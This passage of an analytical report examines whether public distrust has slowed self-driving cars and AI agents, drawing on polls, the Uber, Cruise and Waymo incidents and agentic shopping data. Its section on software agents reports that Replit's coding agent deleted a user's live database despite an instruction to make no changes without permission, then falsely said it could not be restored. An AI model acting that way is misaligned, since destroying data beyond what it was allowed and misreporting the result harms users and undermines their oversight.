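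The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues gives this objection only limited support. Average aversion was −0.28 for high-stakes tasks and −0.17 for low-stakes ones. The objection predicts a difference in this direction, but it could be due to chance. Aversion in field studies was −0.25, close to the −0.21 elsewhere, although only 21 of the 440 results came from the field. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion generally shrinks as studies become more realistic, but studies that measured behaviour or rewarded people for good decisions did not differ clearly from the rest.

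Low stakes are less of a problem when comparing groups. Even if small sums made everyone more willing to delegate, people who had seen errors would still be less willing than people who had not, though the size of the gap might change with more money at risk. Recruitment is a harder problem because, as with the surveys of AI users, the people who distrust AI most may never take part.

The experiments could also understate reliance. In the original work on algorithm aversion, people who chose to be paid based on the model's forecasts still had to enter their own forecast for every student, so delegating saved them no work. A real agent can save its user an hour of searching for flights, and some people will accept a few errors to save that time.

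## What happened after well-known failures

Self-driving cars have the longest record of well-known failures outside the laboratory. AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers since at least 2016 whether they would be afraid to ride in one.

### How a before-and-after comparison works

The simplest estimate of a failure's effect is the share of people who fear the product afterwards minus the share who feared it before. This works only if the pollster asked the same question both times, since changing the answer options can move the result by more than most accidents would. Both surveys also need to be close to the event, because in two years people have time to use the product, read about other accidents and forget this one.

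AAA's surveys of about 1,000 drivers have a margin of error of about four points. Because sampling error affects both surveys in a comparison, the margin on the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. A smaller shift could easily go undetected.

Even a large change might have happened without the failure. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group that the failure did not affect, and subtract its change:

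effect = (after − before, affected group) − (after − before, comparison group)

A failure that makes national news leaves hardly anyone unaffected, so researchers have to use another technology or another country as the comparison. For example, if fear of robotaxis rises by 10 points after a crash while fear of driverless trains rises by 4, the crash added about 6 points to fear of robotaxis, provided the two would otherwise have moved together.

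Failures are unpredictable, so pollsters can rarely plan surveys around them. Most of the evidence comes from annual surveys that happened to run before and after an accident and had no comparison group.

### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator at the wheel, who was supposed to take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

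In December 2017, 63% of American drivers told AAA they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. After the crash, 73% said so (Korosec 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). AAA conducted the second survey unusually soon after the crash, interviewing 1,014 drivers on 5–8 April (The Detroit Bureau). Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the increase, which was largest among millennials, from 49% to 64% (MIT Technology Review, *Americans really don’t trust self-driving cars*).

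The crash in Tempe may not have caused all of the rise in fear. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* points to a second death that March, in a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. Fear had also changed by a larger amount without a famous crash. *Majority of Americans Fear Riding in Self-Driving Cars, Poll Finds* (Gajanan, 2017) put it at 78% in early 2017, the same as a year before, and it then fell by 15 points in under a year. If the December survey's figure was unusually low by chance, part of the later rise was only a return to normal.

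Fear of self-driving cars was still elevated a year after the crash, with 71% of people surveyed saying they were afraid (Los Angeles Times' *The American public is still very afraid of self-driving cars, survey finds* (2019)). But more than half of drivers still wanted semi-autonomous features in their next car, not clearly below the 59% who wanted autonomous technology in 2017. The crash seems to have made people much warier of driverless cars than of cars that assist a driver.

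Uber halted its tests in every city right after the crash, and Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's testing in the state on 26 March. Both decisions came before AAA interviewed anyone, although Uber and Ducey could have anticipated a public reaction. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May, resumed limited testing in Pittsburgh in December, and sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

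Waymo, a self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, kept testing in Arizona. In December 2018 it opened a paid taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, near where Herzberg died. About seven in ten American drivers were then afraid to ride in a self-driving car. On most of Waymo's first paid rides, an employee sat behind the wheel. Public unease may have been one reason, but the technology was immature enough that a careful company would have wanted a backup driver anyway.

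### AAA's later surveys

AAA's results do not follow the best-known accidents closely.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car (%) | Well-known failure since the previous survey listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 | 78 | – |
| December 2017 | 63 | – |
| April 2018 | 73 | Uber in Tempe; Tesla on Autopilot |
| Early 2019 | 71 | – |
| 2022 | 55 | – |
| 2023 | 68 | – |
| 2024 | 66 | Cruise in San Francisco |
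| January 2025 | 61 | – |

The biggest rise in the table, 13 points between 2022 and 2023, did not follow any single crash as prominent as the one in Tempe (Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*). Some of it may have come from undecided people making up their minds. According to Kelley Blue Book, 15% of drivers in 2022 said they would trust a self-driving car, which leaves about 30% unsure. By 2024, the share who were unsure had fallen to 25% (Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*) and the share who would trust one to 9%.

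AAA's Greg Brannon said in 2024 that the increase in fear was unsurprising, given "numerous and well-publicized incidents" (AutoVision News' *AVs Fail To Gain Consumer Trust*). Such incidents may explain the rise between 2022 and 2023. However, fear was two points lower in 2024 than in 2023, although a Cruise robotaxi had seriously injured a pedestrian in between. Given the margin of error, fear is unlikely to have risen nationally by more than about four points over that period. F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported a further drop to 61%, which could be due to chance.

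The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety runs a separate, larger survey, with a probability sample of about 2,000 drivers a year. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reported a statistically significant fall in comfort with fully self-driving taxis over those years. Trust in fully self-driving vehicles also fell, but trust rose in systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge.

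In this survey, comfort with fully automated subways and trains rose while comfort with fully automated taxis, private cars and buses fell. A general turn against automation would probably have affected trains too, so the cause is probably specific to road vehicles. The foundation suggests it was news coverage of robotaxis, which had driven past stopped school buses and through active police scenes. But the foundation tested for steady trends over seven years, not for jumps after particular incidents, so its results cannot link the decline to any one incident.

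The foundation also compared the answers of 316 drivers surveyed in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. Of those who had originally preferred a fully self-driving car, 57% later chose less automation. This is weak evidence of disillusionment, because the group had only about 49 people and their preferred level of automation could only stay the same or fall. Nearly half of those who had wanted no automation later wanted some.

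### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, ran one of San Francisco's two robotaxi services in 2023. In August the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo expand. Mission Local (2023) reported that Cruise had permission at the time for 303 cars in the city and that its chief executive thought San Francisco could handle "several thousand".

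In a September 2023 poll of 458 San Francisco voters, 51% opposed letting driverless cars carry passengers in the city and 44% supported it (GrowSF's *September 2023 Poll Results* (2023)). The poll was for GrowSF, a local political group that welcomes technology companies, and the interviews ended on 21 September, eleven days before the collision.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

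The next day, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving cars. The officials saw a video that ended at the first stop, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, according to the suspension order (California DMV, 2023). The department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate and test without a driver, but Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver aboard.

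Cruise later published the findings of a three-month investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video for officials, but that transmission problems had stopped them from seeing the pedestrian being dragged. Employees had not described the dragging aloud. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the firm found no intentional deception and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials.

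Federal prosecutors brought a criminal charge against Cruise over a written report it had sent to the national road safety regulator. Cruise admitted that the report was false and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the charge (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

### Whether opinion or the regulator decided Cruise's fate

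The California DMV's loss of confidence in Cruise was almost certainly the decisive reason for the suspension. In *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department said that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. These stated grounds are weak evidence of its motive by themselves. The regulations would hardly let it suspend a permit because a company was unpopular, so it would have had to cite safety even if it was responding to voters.

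Voters opposed robotaxis before the collision, but the state had just allowed more of them. Cruise did not tell the media that its car had dragged a pedestrian, so the public could hardly have pressed the DMV to act on it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits eleven days after it received the full video.

Waymo is the best comparison because it ran the same kind of service on the same streets in front of the same public, and it kept operating. If opposition to robotaxis in general had driven the decision, Waymo should have faced restrictions too.

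Public opposition may still have played a smaller part. San Francisco had asked the commission to require safety standards before allowing expansion, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (San Francisco City Attorney, 2023). InsideEVs reported that the DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a crash with a fire truck. A regulator may watch a company more closely and lose patience sooner when many people in a city are complaining. But complaints alone had achieved little. Two years later, local officials noted in the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution No. 26-16* (2025) that state regulators had not adopted their requests for performance standards and gradual deployment.

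Distrust better explains what Cruise did next. Two days after the suspension, it halted driverless operations nationwide, although California's order applied only within the state. The company said it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). This looks like company anticipation, one of the four routes by which distrust could affect deployment. But the software Cruise used in other cities also had an unexplained fault, and another injury would have been ruinous whatever people thought of robotaxis.

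In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand the business (GM, 2024). Public opinion had no visible role in that decision, but the suspension probably contributed, because Cruise spent much of 2024 rebuilding while Waymo grew.

Support for robotaxis in San Francisco rose 23 points between two GrowSF polls that asked the same question nearly two years apart, far more than the margin of error of about six points. In the later poll, in July 2025, 67% of 802 voters were in favour and 29% were against (GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025)). Support could have fallen sharply after the collision and recovered between the polls. The city's robotaxis had also changed, since the company whose car dragged a pedestrian had left and Waymo had taken over the market.

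### Waymo's growth and its freeway ban

Waymo gave about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports more than half a million a week in November 2026. It also gives the results of Waymo's own safety analysis, in which the company's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

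National opinion of robotaxis did not improve as Waymo's record did. In September 2025, 42% of Americans expected widespread driverless cars to increase deaths and injuries, up from 34% in an earlier poll (YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025); YouGov's *Driverless Cars*). In February 2026, 71% of 5,119 adults told Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable riding in one, and 7% said they would be very or extremely comfortable (Bishop (2026), *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

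Waymo could grow anyway because it needs few of these people. If a typical customer takes two rides a week, half a million rides a week require only 250,000 customers, about 0.1% of American adults. The 7% who would be very comfortable riding number nearly 19 million. Many of them live where Waymo does not operate, so the number of cars and cities has probably limited its growth more than distrust has.

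Feeling uncomfortable in a driverless car doesn't rule out riding in one either. In July 2025, 56% of Americans said they were unlikely to try a self-driving taxi if one were available (Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025)). If that share was the same when Pew asked about comfort, at least 15% of adults would have been uncomfortable in a driverless car but not unlikely to try one.

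On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also describes a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo could still use ordinary streets (Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026)).

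Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Freeway testing with trained specialists in the cars would continue, according to *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026). The freeway pause was the second of the year.

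Like Cruise, Waymo stopped a service in places where no regulator had ordered it to. But public distrust need not be the reason, because cars that misread construction zones in California would probably misread them in Arizona. Waymo also limited the pause to the roads where its cars had made the mistakes, and a company trying mainly to calm the public might have suspended more.

The ban came despite Waymo's strong average safety record, and Waymo said the freeway incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The ban and the record can be consistent, because a car that is safer than a human driver on most streets can still have a specific fault that might kill road workers, and injury statistics would not reveal that fault until someone was hurt.

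It is too early to tell whether the ban has changed public opinion. The AAA Foundation usually runs its survey in July or August, so its next results would come more than half a year after the event. Earlier mishaps seem to have done little harm to public opinion in San Francisco. Hundreds of Waymo cars blocked intersections there during power cuts in December 2025, and Waymo later recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after floodwater swept one into a creek in San Antonio.

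A San Francisco Chronicle poll the following May, covered in Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, still found that 42% of voters considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% had a negative view, and 39% had mixed feelings. Among voters with either a positive or a negative view, 70% were positive, the same share as in GrowSF's poll ten months earlier. The two polls used different questions, so this comparison could miss a modest decline.

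### Whether riding changes people's minds

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. In Bishop's analysis, 40% of past riders would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had never done so. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults for *America meets the self-driving car* and found that 72% of past riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else.

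The problem is that people who already feel comfortable are the ones who book a ride. Past riders also differ from other people in age and sex. About 13% of adults aged 25 to 44 had taken a ride, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over, and men were more than twice as likely as women to have taken one.

Only 7% of adults in that survey had ridden in a self-driving car, so even if riding accounted for the whole 51-point gap, it would have raised the national share who felt comfortable by only 3.6 points (0.07 × 51). The effect could be far larger in a city where many residents have ridden in one.

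Studies that survey people before and after a ride avoid part of the problem. In *Evaluating the acceptance of autonomous vehicles in the future* (2023), 78% of participants expected a good experience and all reported one afterwards. This shows the ride went well, but everyone had agreed to take it, and people who accept a free demonstration may be polite about it. *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023) recruited 161 people, similar in age and gender to the local population, for a ride in a driverless shuttle. They were warier of driving near the shuttles than of walking near them both before and after the ride, so a good ride doesn't remove every worry.

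Comparing cities gives some further support. In June 2026, 36% of people in Austin considered self-driving vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston (FOX 4's *Poll* (2026)). Waymo had served Austin for about a year longer. But Austin also has younger residents and a large technology industry, so people there may have been friendlier to robotaxis from the start. The poll came from a group that campaigns on autonomous vehicle safety.

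Having robotaxis in Los Angeles County evidently hasn't been enough, so far, to make most residents trust them. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 county residents between February and May 2026, when Waymo was already operating there. Only 5% had recently used a driverless ride service, and most doubted that such services were safe (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). The county is very large, though, and many residents rarely see a robotaxi.

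Researchers could properly measure the effect of riding by giving free rides to randomly chosen residents who applied and surveying the other applicants for comparison. Batur and Pendyala's survey suggests that riding would hardly change people's desire to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something went wrong. About three-quarters of Americans wanted this, and past riders were just as likely to want it as other people. Good experience may make people willing to delegate but not willing to give up a way to intervene.

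### Local opposition without a local crash

Some places have resisted robotaxis before any well-known failure there. In 2025, Boston city councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving car, which would remove most of the reason to run a robotaxi. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature.

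Jobs were a large part of both disputes, and drivers' unions campaigned against the cars. Mass Transit reports that much of the pressure for tighter rules in California has also come from drivers' unions. These disputes are therefore poor evidence that fear of accidents keeps robotaxis out, although unions may find it easier to win over a frightened public.

Who had the power to approve robotaxis also mattered, because the same level of public distrust could block them in one state and have almost no effect in another. San Francisco's officials had objected for years, but California's state agencies decide where robotaxis may run. In New York, a company needed the legislature to change the law, so opponents only had to prevent a vote.

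### Failures of software agents

Failures of software agents usually lose people data or money, and there is much less evidence of how they affect public opinion. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no changes without permission. It then wrongly reported that the database could not be restored.

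Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised. Within days, the company began separating the database the agent uses during development from the one that serves real customers, and announced a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss work without changing any code. An instruction had failed to stop the agent, so Replit added limits that did not depend on the agent following instructions.

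Replit's decision to separate test data from live data may have had nothing to do with public distrust of AI. The separation is ordinary practice in software engineering, and even customers who are enthusiastic about AI want to keep their databases. The publicity probably made Replit act faster, since many potential customers read Lemkin's posts about the incident.

That September, Replit reported that its annualised revenue had grown from under $3 million to about $150 million in less than a year. The failure evidently did not ruin the business. However, most of that year came before the failure, so the figure can't show whether some customers left or others decided not to sign up. Comparing Replit's weekly user numbers before and after July with those of a rival coding agent would be a much better test.

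OpenClaw, the open-source agent that the Virginia Tech students used, became popular in January 2026. Security researchers soon found that an attacker could take control of it if the user opened a malicious link. They also found hundreds of harmful add-ons in its public library. The developers fixed the flaw and began scanning add-ons for malware. Some technology companies told employees not to run OpenClaw on work computers. These bans were third-party conditions, and the companies had good reason to impose them even if their employees trusted the agent.

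Pew asks about concern over AI every year, and the answers hardly changed between June 2025, a month before Lemkin lost his database, and June 2026, after both failures. Any lasting effect of the two failures on general concern was probably small, unless good news about AI offset it.

That is weak evidence about the people who might use these products. Most Americans have probably never heard of Replit or OpenClaw, and a programmer who gave up coding agents after reading Lemkin's posts would barely change the results of a national poll. Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, so a programmer who had lost confidence in coding agents might give the same answer as before.

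### How the cases compare

| Failure | Change in opinion | Who acted | What happened to the service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, March 2018 | National fear up 10 points within weeks and still up 8 a year later | Uber, then Arizona's governor | Uber stopped testing, then resumed on a small scale; Waymo continued |
| Cruise, October 2023 | No clear national rise in fear; support in San Francisco up 23 points over two years | California DMV, then Cruise | Cruise stopped nationwide and GM later ended funding; Waymo continued |
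| Waymo on freeways, November 2026 | Too recent for the annual surveys | California DMV, then Waymo | Freeway rides paused; city rides continued |
| Replit, July 2025 | General concern about AI almost unchanged over the following year | Replit | The company separated test and live databases |
| OpenClaw, early 2026 | General concern about AI almost unchanged over the year | Developers and some employers | Developers fixed the flaw and scanned add-ons; some workplaces banned it |

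The size of the shift in opinion does not predict how severely a company suffered. Fear rose most clearly after Tempe, yet Waymo opened a paid service in the same state nine months later. National fear did not measurably rise after the Cruise collision, but Cruise never recovered. Regulators restricted the company whose car had failed, or the roads where it failed, and left its competitors alone. If general distrust had guided them, they would probably have restricted competitors too.

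These five cases are a small and biased sample. They are well known partly because someone reacted strongly, and they exclude minor failures that companies quietly fixed. Distrust could also have had an effect before the failures, for instance by leading legislators to give the DMV the power to suspend permits.

That power separates the robotaxi cases from the other two. California could take Cruise off the road within a day of deciding it no longer believed the company. Replit's agent needed no permit, so after it deleted a customer's database, Replit itself decided whether to keep offering the agent and which safeguards to add.

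## Records of use and of purchases by agents

Many more Americans use chatbots than two years ago, although they are just as worried about AI as they were then. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% used them every day. Adults under 30, whose concern about AI rose sharply over the same period, are the most likely to use chatbots. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of this age group use them, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over.

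The true rise in use may be larger than 16 points. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, so people who had tried one and stopped counted as users. In 2026 it reported the share who "ever use" one, which should leave out most of those people.

Many people use chatbots despite their worries. Since 71% of adults expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 49% used chatbots, at least 20% of adults were in both groups (71% + 49% − 100%). That is at least two in five chatbot users. But using a chatbot takes less trust than letting an agent act.

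### Use at work and by default

Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work. Employers often choose the software their staff use, so use at work is weaker evidence of willingness than use at home.

Many software developers use AI tools despite distrusting them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. Developers can test code before they rely on it, so they can use a tool that they expect to make mistakes. By contrast, a traveller can't easily check whether an agent has found the best flight without repeating the search.

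Product design can also raise use without any change in trust. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, a larger share than use chatbots. Search engines show these summaries automatically, so people read them without first choosing to use AI.

### Why half of American adults avoid chatbots

Distrust is one of the main reasons people give for not using chatbots, but more people cite lack of interest. Gottfried and colleagues asked the 51% of adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons.

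| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason (%) | Major or minor reason (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not interested | 60 | 83 |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54 | 79 |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45 | 76 |
| Don't know how to use them | 29 | 55 |
| Think others will judge them | 3 | 14 |

At least 62% of non-users gave both lack of interest and privacy as reasons for not using chatbots (83% + 79% − 100%), so many of them would still have no use for one if a company solved the privacy problem. Up to 40% of non-users, or about 20% of all adults, did not consider lack of interest a major reason. Greater trust would be most likely to win over this group.

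Even that estimate depends on what people mean by "not interested". People who expect a chatbot to give wrong answers have little reason to be interested in it, so distrust may also account for part of the top row. Only 5% of non-users said they were extremely or very likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 67% said they were unlikely to.

### OpenAI's Instant Checkout

The first large trial of buying through a chatbot failed within about six months. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, and Etsy, one of the first retailers to join, offered millions of items through it. A user could ask ChatGPT for a vase, choose from its recommendations, confirm the shipping details and pay without leaving the app. The retailer handled delivery, returns and customer support, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026).

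Buyers using Instant Checkout chose the product and approved the payment themselves, so they gave up less control than someone who lets an agent pick a product. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* points out that this kind of shopping gives the software less autonomy than the term "agentic commerce" implies. Fear of losing control is therefore a poor explanation for Instant Checkout's low sales, though buyers may have hesitated to give a chatbot their payment details.

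In early March 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI was scaling the feature back after its staff realised that people researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. On 24 March OpenAI said that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". It said retailers would use their own checkouts and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find products. The two accounts are compatible, since an inflexible checkout could be the reason people did not buy.

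Few shops had joined ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. The Information counted only a dozen live merchants from Shopify, which provides online shops for millions of businesses, although Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30. With so few shops, total sales would have been small even if every ChatGPT user had fully trusted the feature. But Etsy also sold little through Instant Checkout, despite its huge range, so a shortage of products can't be the whole explanation.

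The checkout also lacked features that shoppers expect. In October 2025 an executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that the checkout needed live stock information, coupons, loyalty points and store pick-up, but it never got all of them. Forrester describes chatbots that showed out-of-stock products because they had access to shops' listings but not to their planned availability.

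Walmart's results come closest to isolating the effect of paying inside ChatGPT. Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, told Wired that shoppers bought products sold inside the chatbot at about a third of the rate of products that required clicking through to Walmart's website. All these shoppers had already accepted ChatGPT's help in finding something, so distrust of AI advice can't easily explain the gap. They may have been unwilling to pay through a chatbot. Danker attributed the gap to shoppers' fear of receiving five separate boxes, because Instant Checkout sold one item at a time and ignored what was already in their Walmart cart. Differences between the two groups of products may also have contributed.

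Walmart has since built an app inside ChatGPT that links to a customer's Walmart account and takes payment through Walmart. If people buy through the app as readily as on the website, they evidently don't mind shopping in a chatbot itself. But that wouldn't show whether the cart or paying a familiar company made the difference. Walmart could test this by offering some customers a shared cart with OpenAI's payment system and others the same cart with Walmart's.

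Retailers had their own reasons to prefer the new arrangement. Marshal Cohen, an adviser at the research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that a retailer wants to show a customer other products, which it can't do if the chatbot completes the sale. An Expedia executive said that travellers wanted to book with a brand they trusted rather than within an AI platform. Expedia earns more from customers who come to it directly, so the executive's claim is weak evidence of what travellers want.

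### Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 2026

By the next holiday season, people could delegate much more. Meta had released Muse in September, and other companies offered agents that could fill a cart and pay. Even so, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said that month that people had adopted AI for shopping but not yet for paying (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026).

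From 27 to 30 November, Stripe recorded $20 million in agent-placed orders. Landymore compares this with the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same weekend in 2025:

$20 million / $40 billion = 0.0005 = 0.05%

Agents therefore placed orders worth about $1 for every $2,000 that Stripe handled. The true share for 2026 is probably a little lower, because the $40 billion figure is from 2025 and online spending has grown since.

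The second record comes from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network between 26 and 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. Over those days, Forter approved $9.9 billion in orders from people and agents combined, 19% more than in 2025.

Growth of 197-fold and a share of 0.05% can both be true if agents placed almost no orders in 2025. Forter doesn't publish the agents' share, but if it matched Stripe's, agents would have placed $5 million of the $9.9 billion, or about 23,000 orders at Forter's average of $218. Dividing by 197 gives about 115 orders in 2025, across a global network of shops. A few hundred enthusiasts placing one order each could have made that count several times larger, so the size of the multiple means very little.

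An earlier jump of similar size did not lead to many purchases. According to eCommerceNews, Forter saw visits by agents rise by 18,510%, or about 186-fold, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Retailers were still reporting disappointing sales through ChatGPT the following March. Although Forter counted visits rather than orders, the increase shows how easily a new product can produce a huge multiple from a tiny base.

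Growth within the autumn is more informative, because it started from a less tiny base. Agents placed 16 times as many orders on Forter's network at the end of November as in the first week of September. If Stripe's 0.05% share grew 16-fold, it would reach 0.8%. That much growth is doubtful, because the increase on Forter's network coincided with Muse's launch and the busiest shopping days of the year.

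Stripe's daily figures show that spending through agents was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*). The number of shoppers using agents rose by 49% and the number of purchases by 71%, so the average shopper made about 15% more purchases, and the average purchase was about 14% larger. People spend more on Black Friday with or without agents, so part of this increase was unrelated to growing acceptance.

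### What the records leave out

Holiday reports often combine orders placed by agents with visits and sales that AI only influenced. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reports early Adobe data showing that visits to retail sites from AI services rose more than 150% from 2025. These visitors are mostly people who asked for advice and then clicked through to a shop. Bisaha reported the National Retail Federation's finding that 59% of shoppers planned to use AI over the weekend, but that figure measures intentions and could include someone who planned only to ask a chatbot for one gift idea.

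| Record | What it counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe | Value of orders that agents placed and Stripe processed | Orders through other payment companies; possibly many by OpenAI's agents |
| Forter | Orders at its client shops that it identifies as placed by agents | Other shops; agents it fails to recognise; agents' share of all orders |
| Adobe | Visits to retail sites from AI services | Whether the visitor bought anything; advice that people followed without clicking |
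| National Retail Federation | Shoppers' plans to use AI | What they did; whether an agent placed the order |

The gap in Stripe's data is probably modest. According to Konrad (2026), in *Data*, Stripe's wallet, Link, served about 200 agents by October, including Muse and Grok, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet use it for purchases by agents. OpenAI's two products placed 20% of agents' orders on Forter's network in the last week of November. If Stripe's count missed all of OpenAI's orders and OpenAI had a similar share elsewhere, adding them would raise the total from $20 million to $25 million, and the share would still be about 0.06%.

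Forter's figures, by contrast, may overstate growth. An agent that clicks through a shop's ordinary pages looks much like a person, and Forter has added tools for detecting agents. If it recognised a smaller proportion of them in 2025, some of the 197-fold increase came from better detection. But the increase would still be large unless Forter had missed nearly all of them that year.

Merchants can't fill these gaps. PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90% of merchants saw signs of AI shopping, but none of those selling through their own websites or apps could consistently track an AI-driven visit through to a purchase.

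None of these records show how many orders the buyer approved before the agent placed them, so a rise in orders placed by agents doesn't show that people have stopped wanting approval steps.

### Whether distrust explains the low share

The surveys of willingness suggest that distrust alone can't explain why agents place so few orders. In Accenture's survey, 9% of people said they would let an agent choose and pay on its own. If these people account for 9% of spending and were behind every agent order that Stripe recorded, agents handled only about 0.6% of their spending. Even if only 1% of people were truly willing, the figure would be 5%. Willing people must be held back mostly by something other than distrust.

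Retail Brew's *Why agentic shopping adoption remains low despite the hype* reports a similar gap in a survey by the logistics company Radial, in which 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant but only 6% had tried it. Some of those who were open to it but had never tried it were probably only expressing tolerance, as people do when they say they are glad an agent exists for others.

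Poor performance is a strong rival explanation. In Visa's test of 22 agents, only 57% of the 330 shopping trips succeeded, even counting a suitable suggestion as a success. Wahba reports that many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether a television had to work well for games.

A success rate of 57% could put off a shopper who has no particular distrust of AI. If a successful trip saves her an amount of time *b* and a failed one costs her *c*, using the agent saves time on average only when

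0.57 × *b* > 0.43 × *c*, or *c* < 1.33 × *b*

If a success saves her 30 minutes, using the agent is worthwhile only if a failure wastes less than about 40. Rejecting an unsuitable suggestion takes her almost no time, but returning the wrong television could easily take longer than 40 minutes. Agents should therefore appeal to her more when she can check their choice before they pay, even if she judges their accuracy perfectly.

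Visa's average may understate what shoppers experience. The test weighted all 22 agents equally, but Muse alone placed 53% of agents' orders on Forter's network in the last full week of November. The products in the test were also harder to choose than a detergent refill. Visa's commercial interest in agents is another reason to treat the average with caution.

Limited access to shops has also held agents back, and the autumn's growth is the best evidence of this. ChatGPT's checkout and Google's agent buy through *commerce protocols*, standards by which a shop opens its checkout to agents, so they can buy only from shops that support them. Muse, Grok and some others use a shop's ordinary pages as a person would, so they can buy from almost any shop that doesn't block them. On Forter's network, these agents placed 15% of all agent orders in the week of 7 September and 80% in the week of 23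 November.

Combined with the 16-fold rise in all agents' orders, these shares imply that orders through shops' ordinary pages grew roughly 85-fold and orders through protocols about fourfold. The estimate is rough because the dates don't match exactly. No poll recorded a comparable change in trust that autumn. Purchases grew mostly because new agents could reach more shops, and because Meta gave Muse away and promoted it heavily. Distrust can't have kept orders at their September level, though it could still limit how far they rise.

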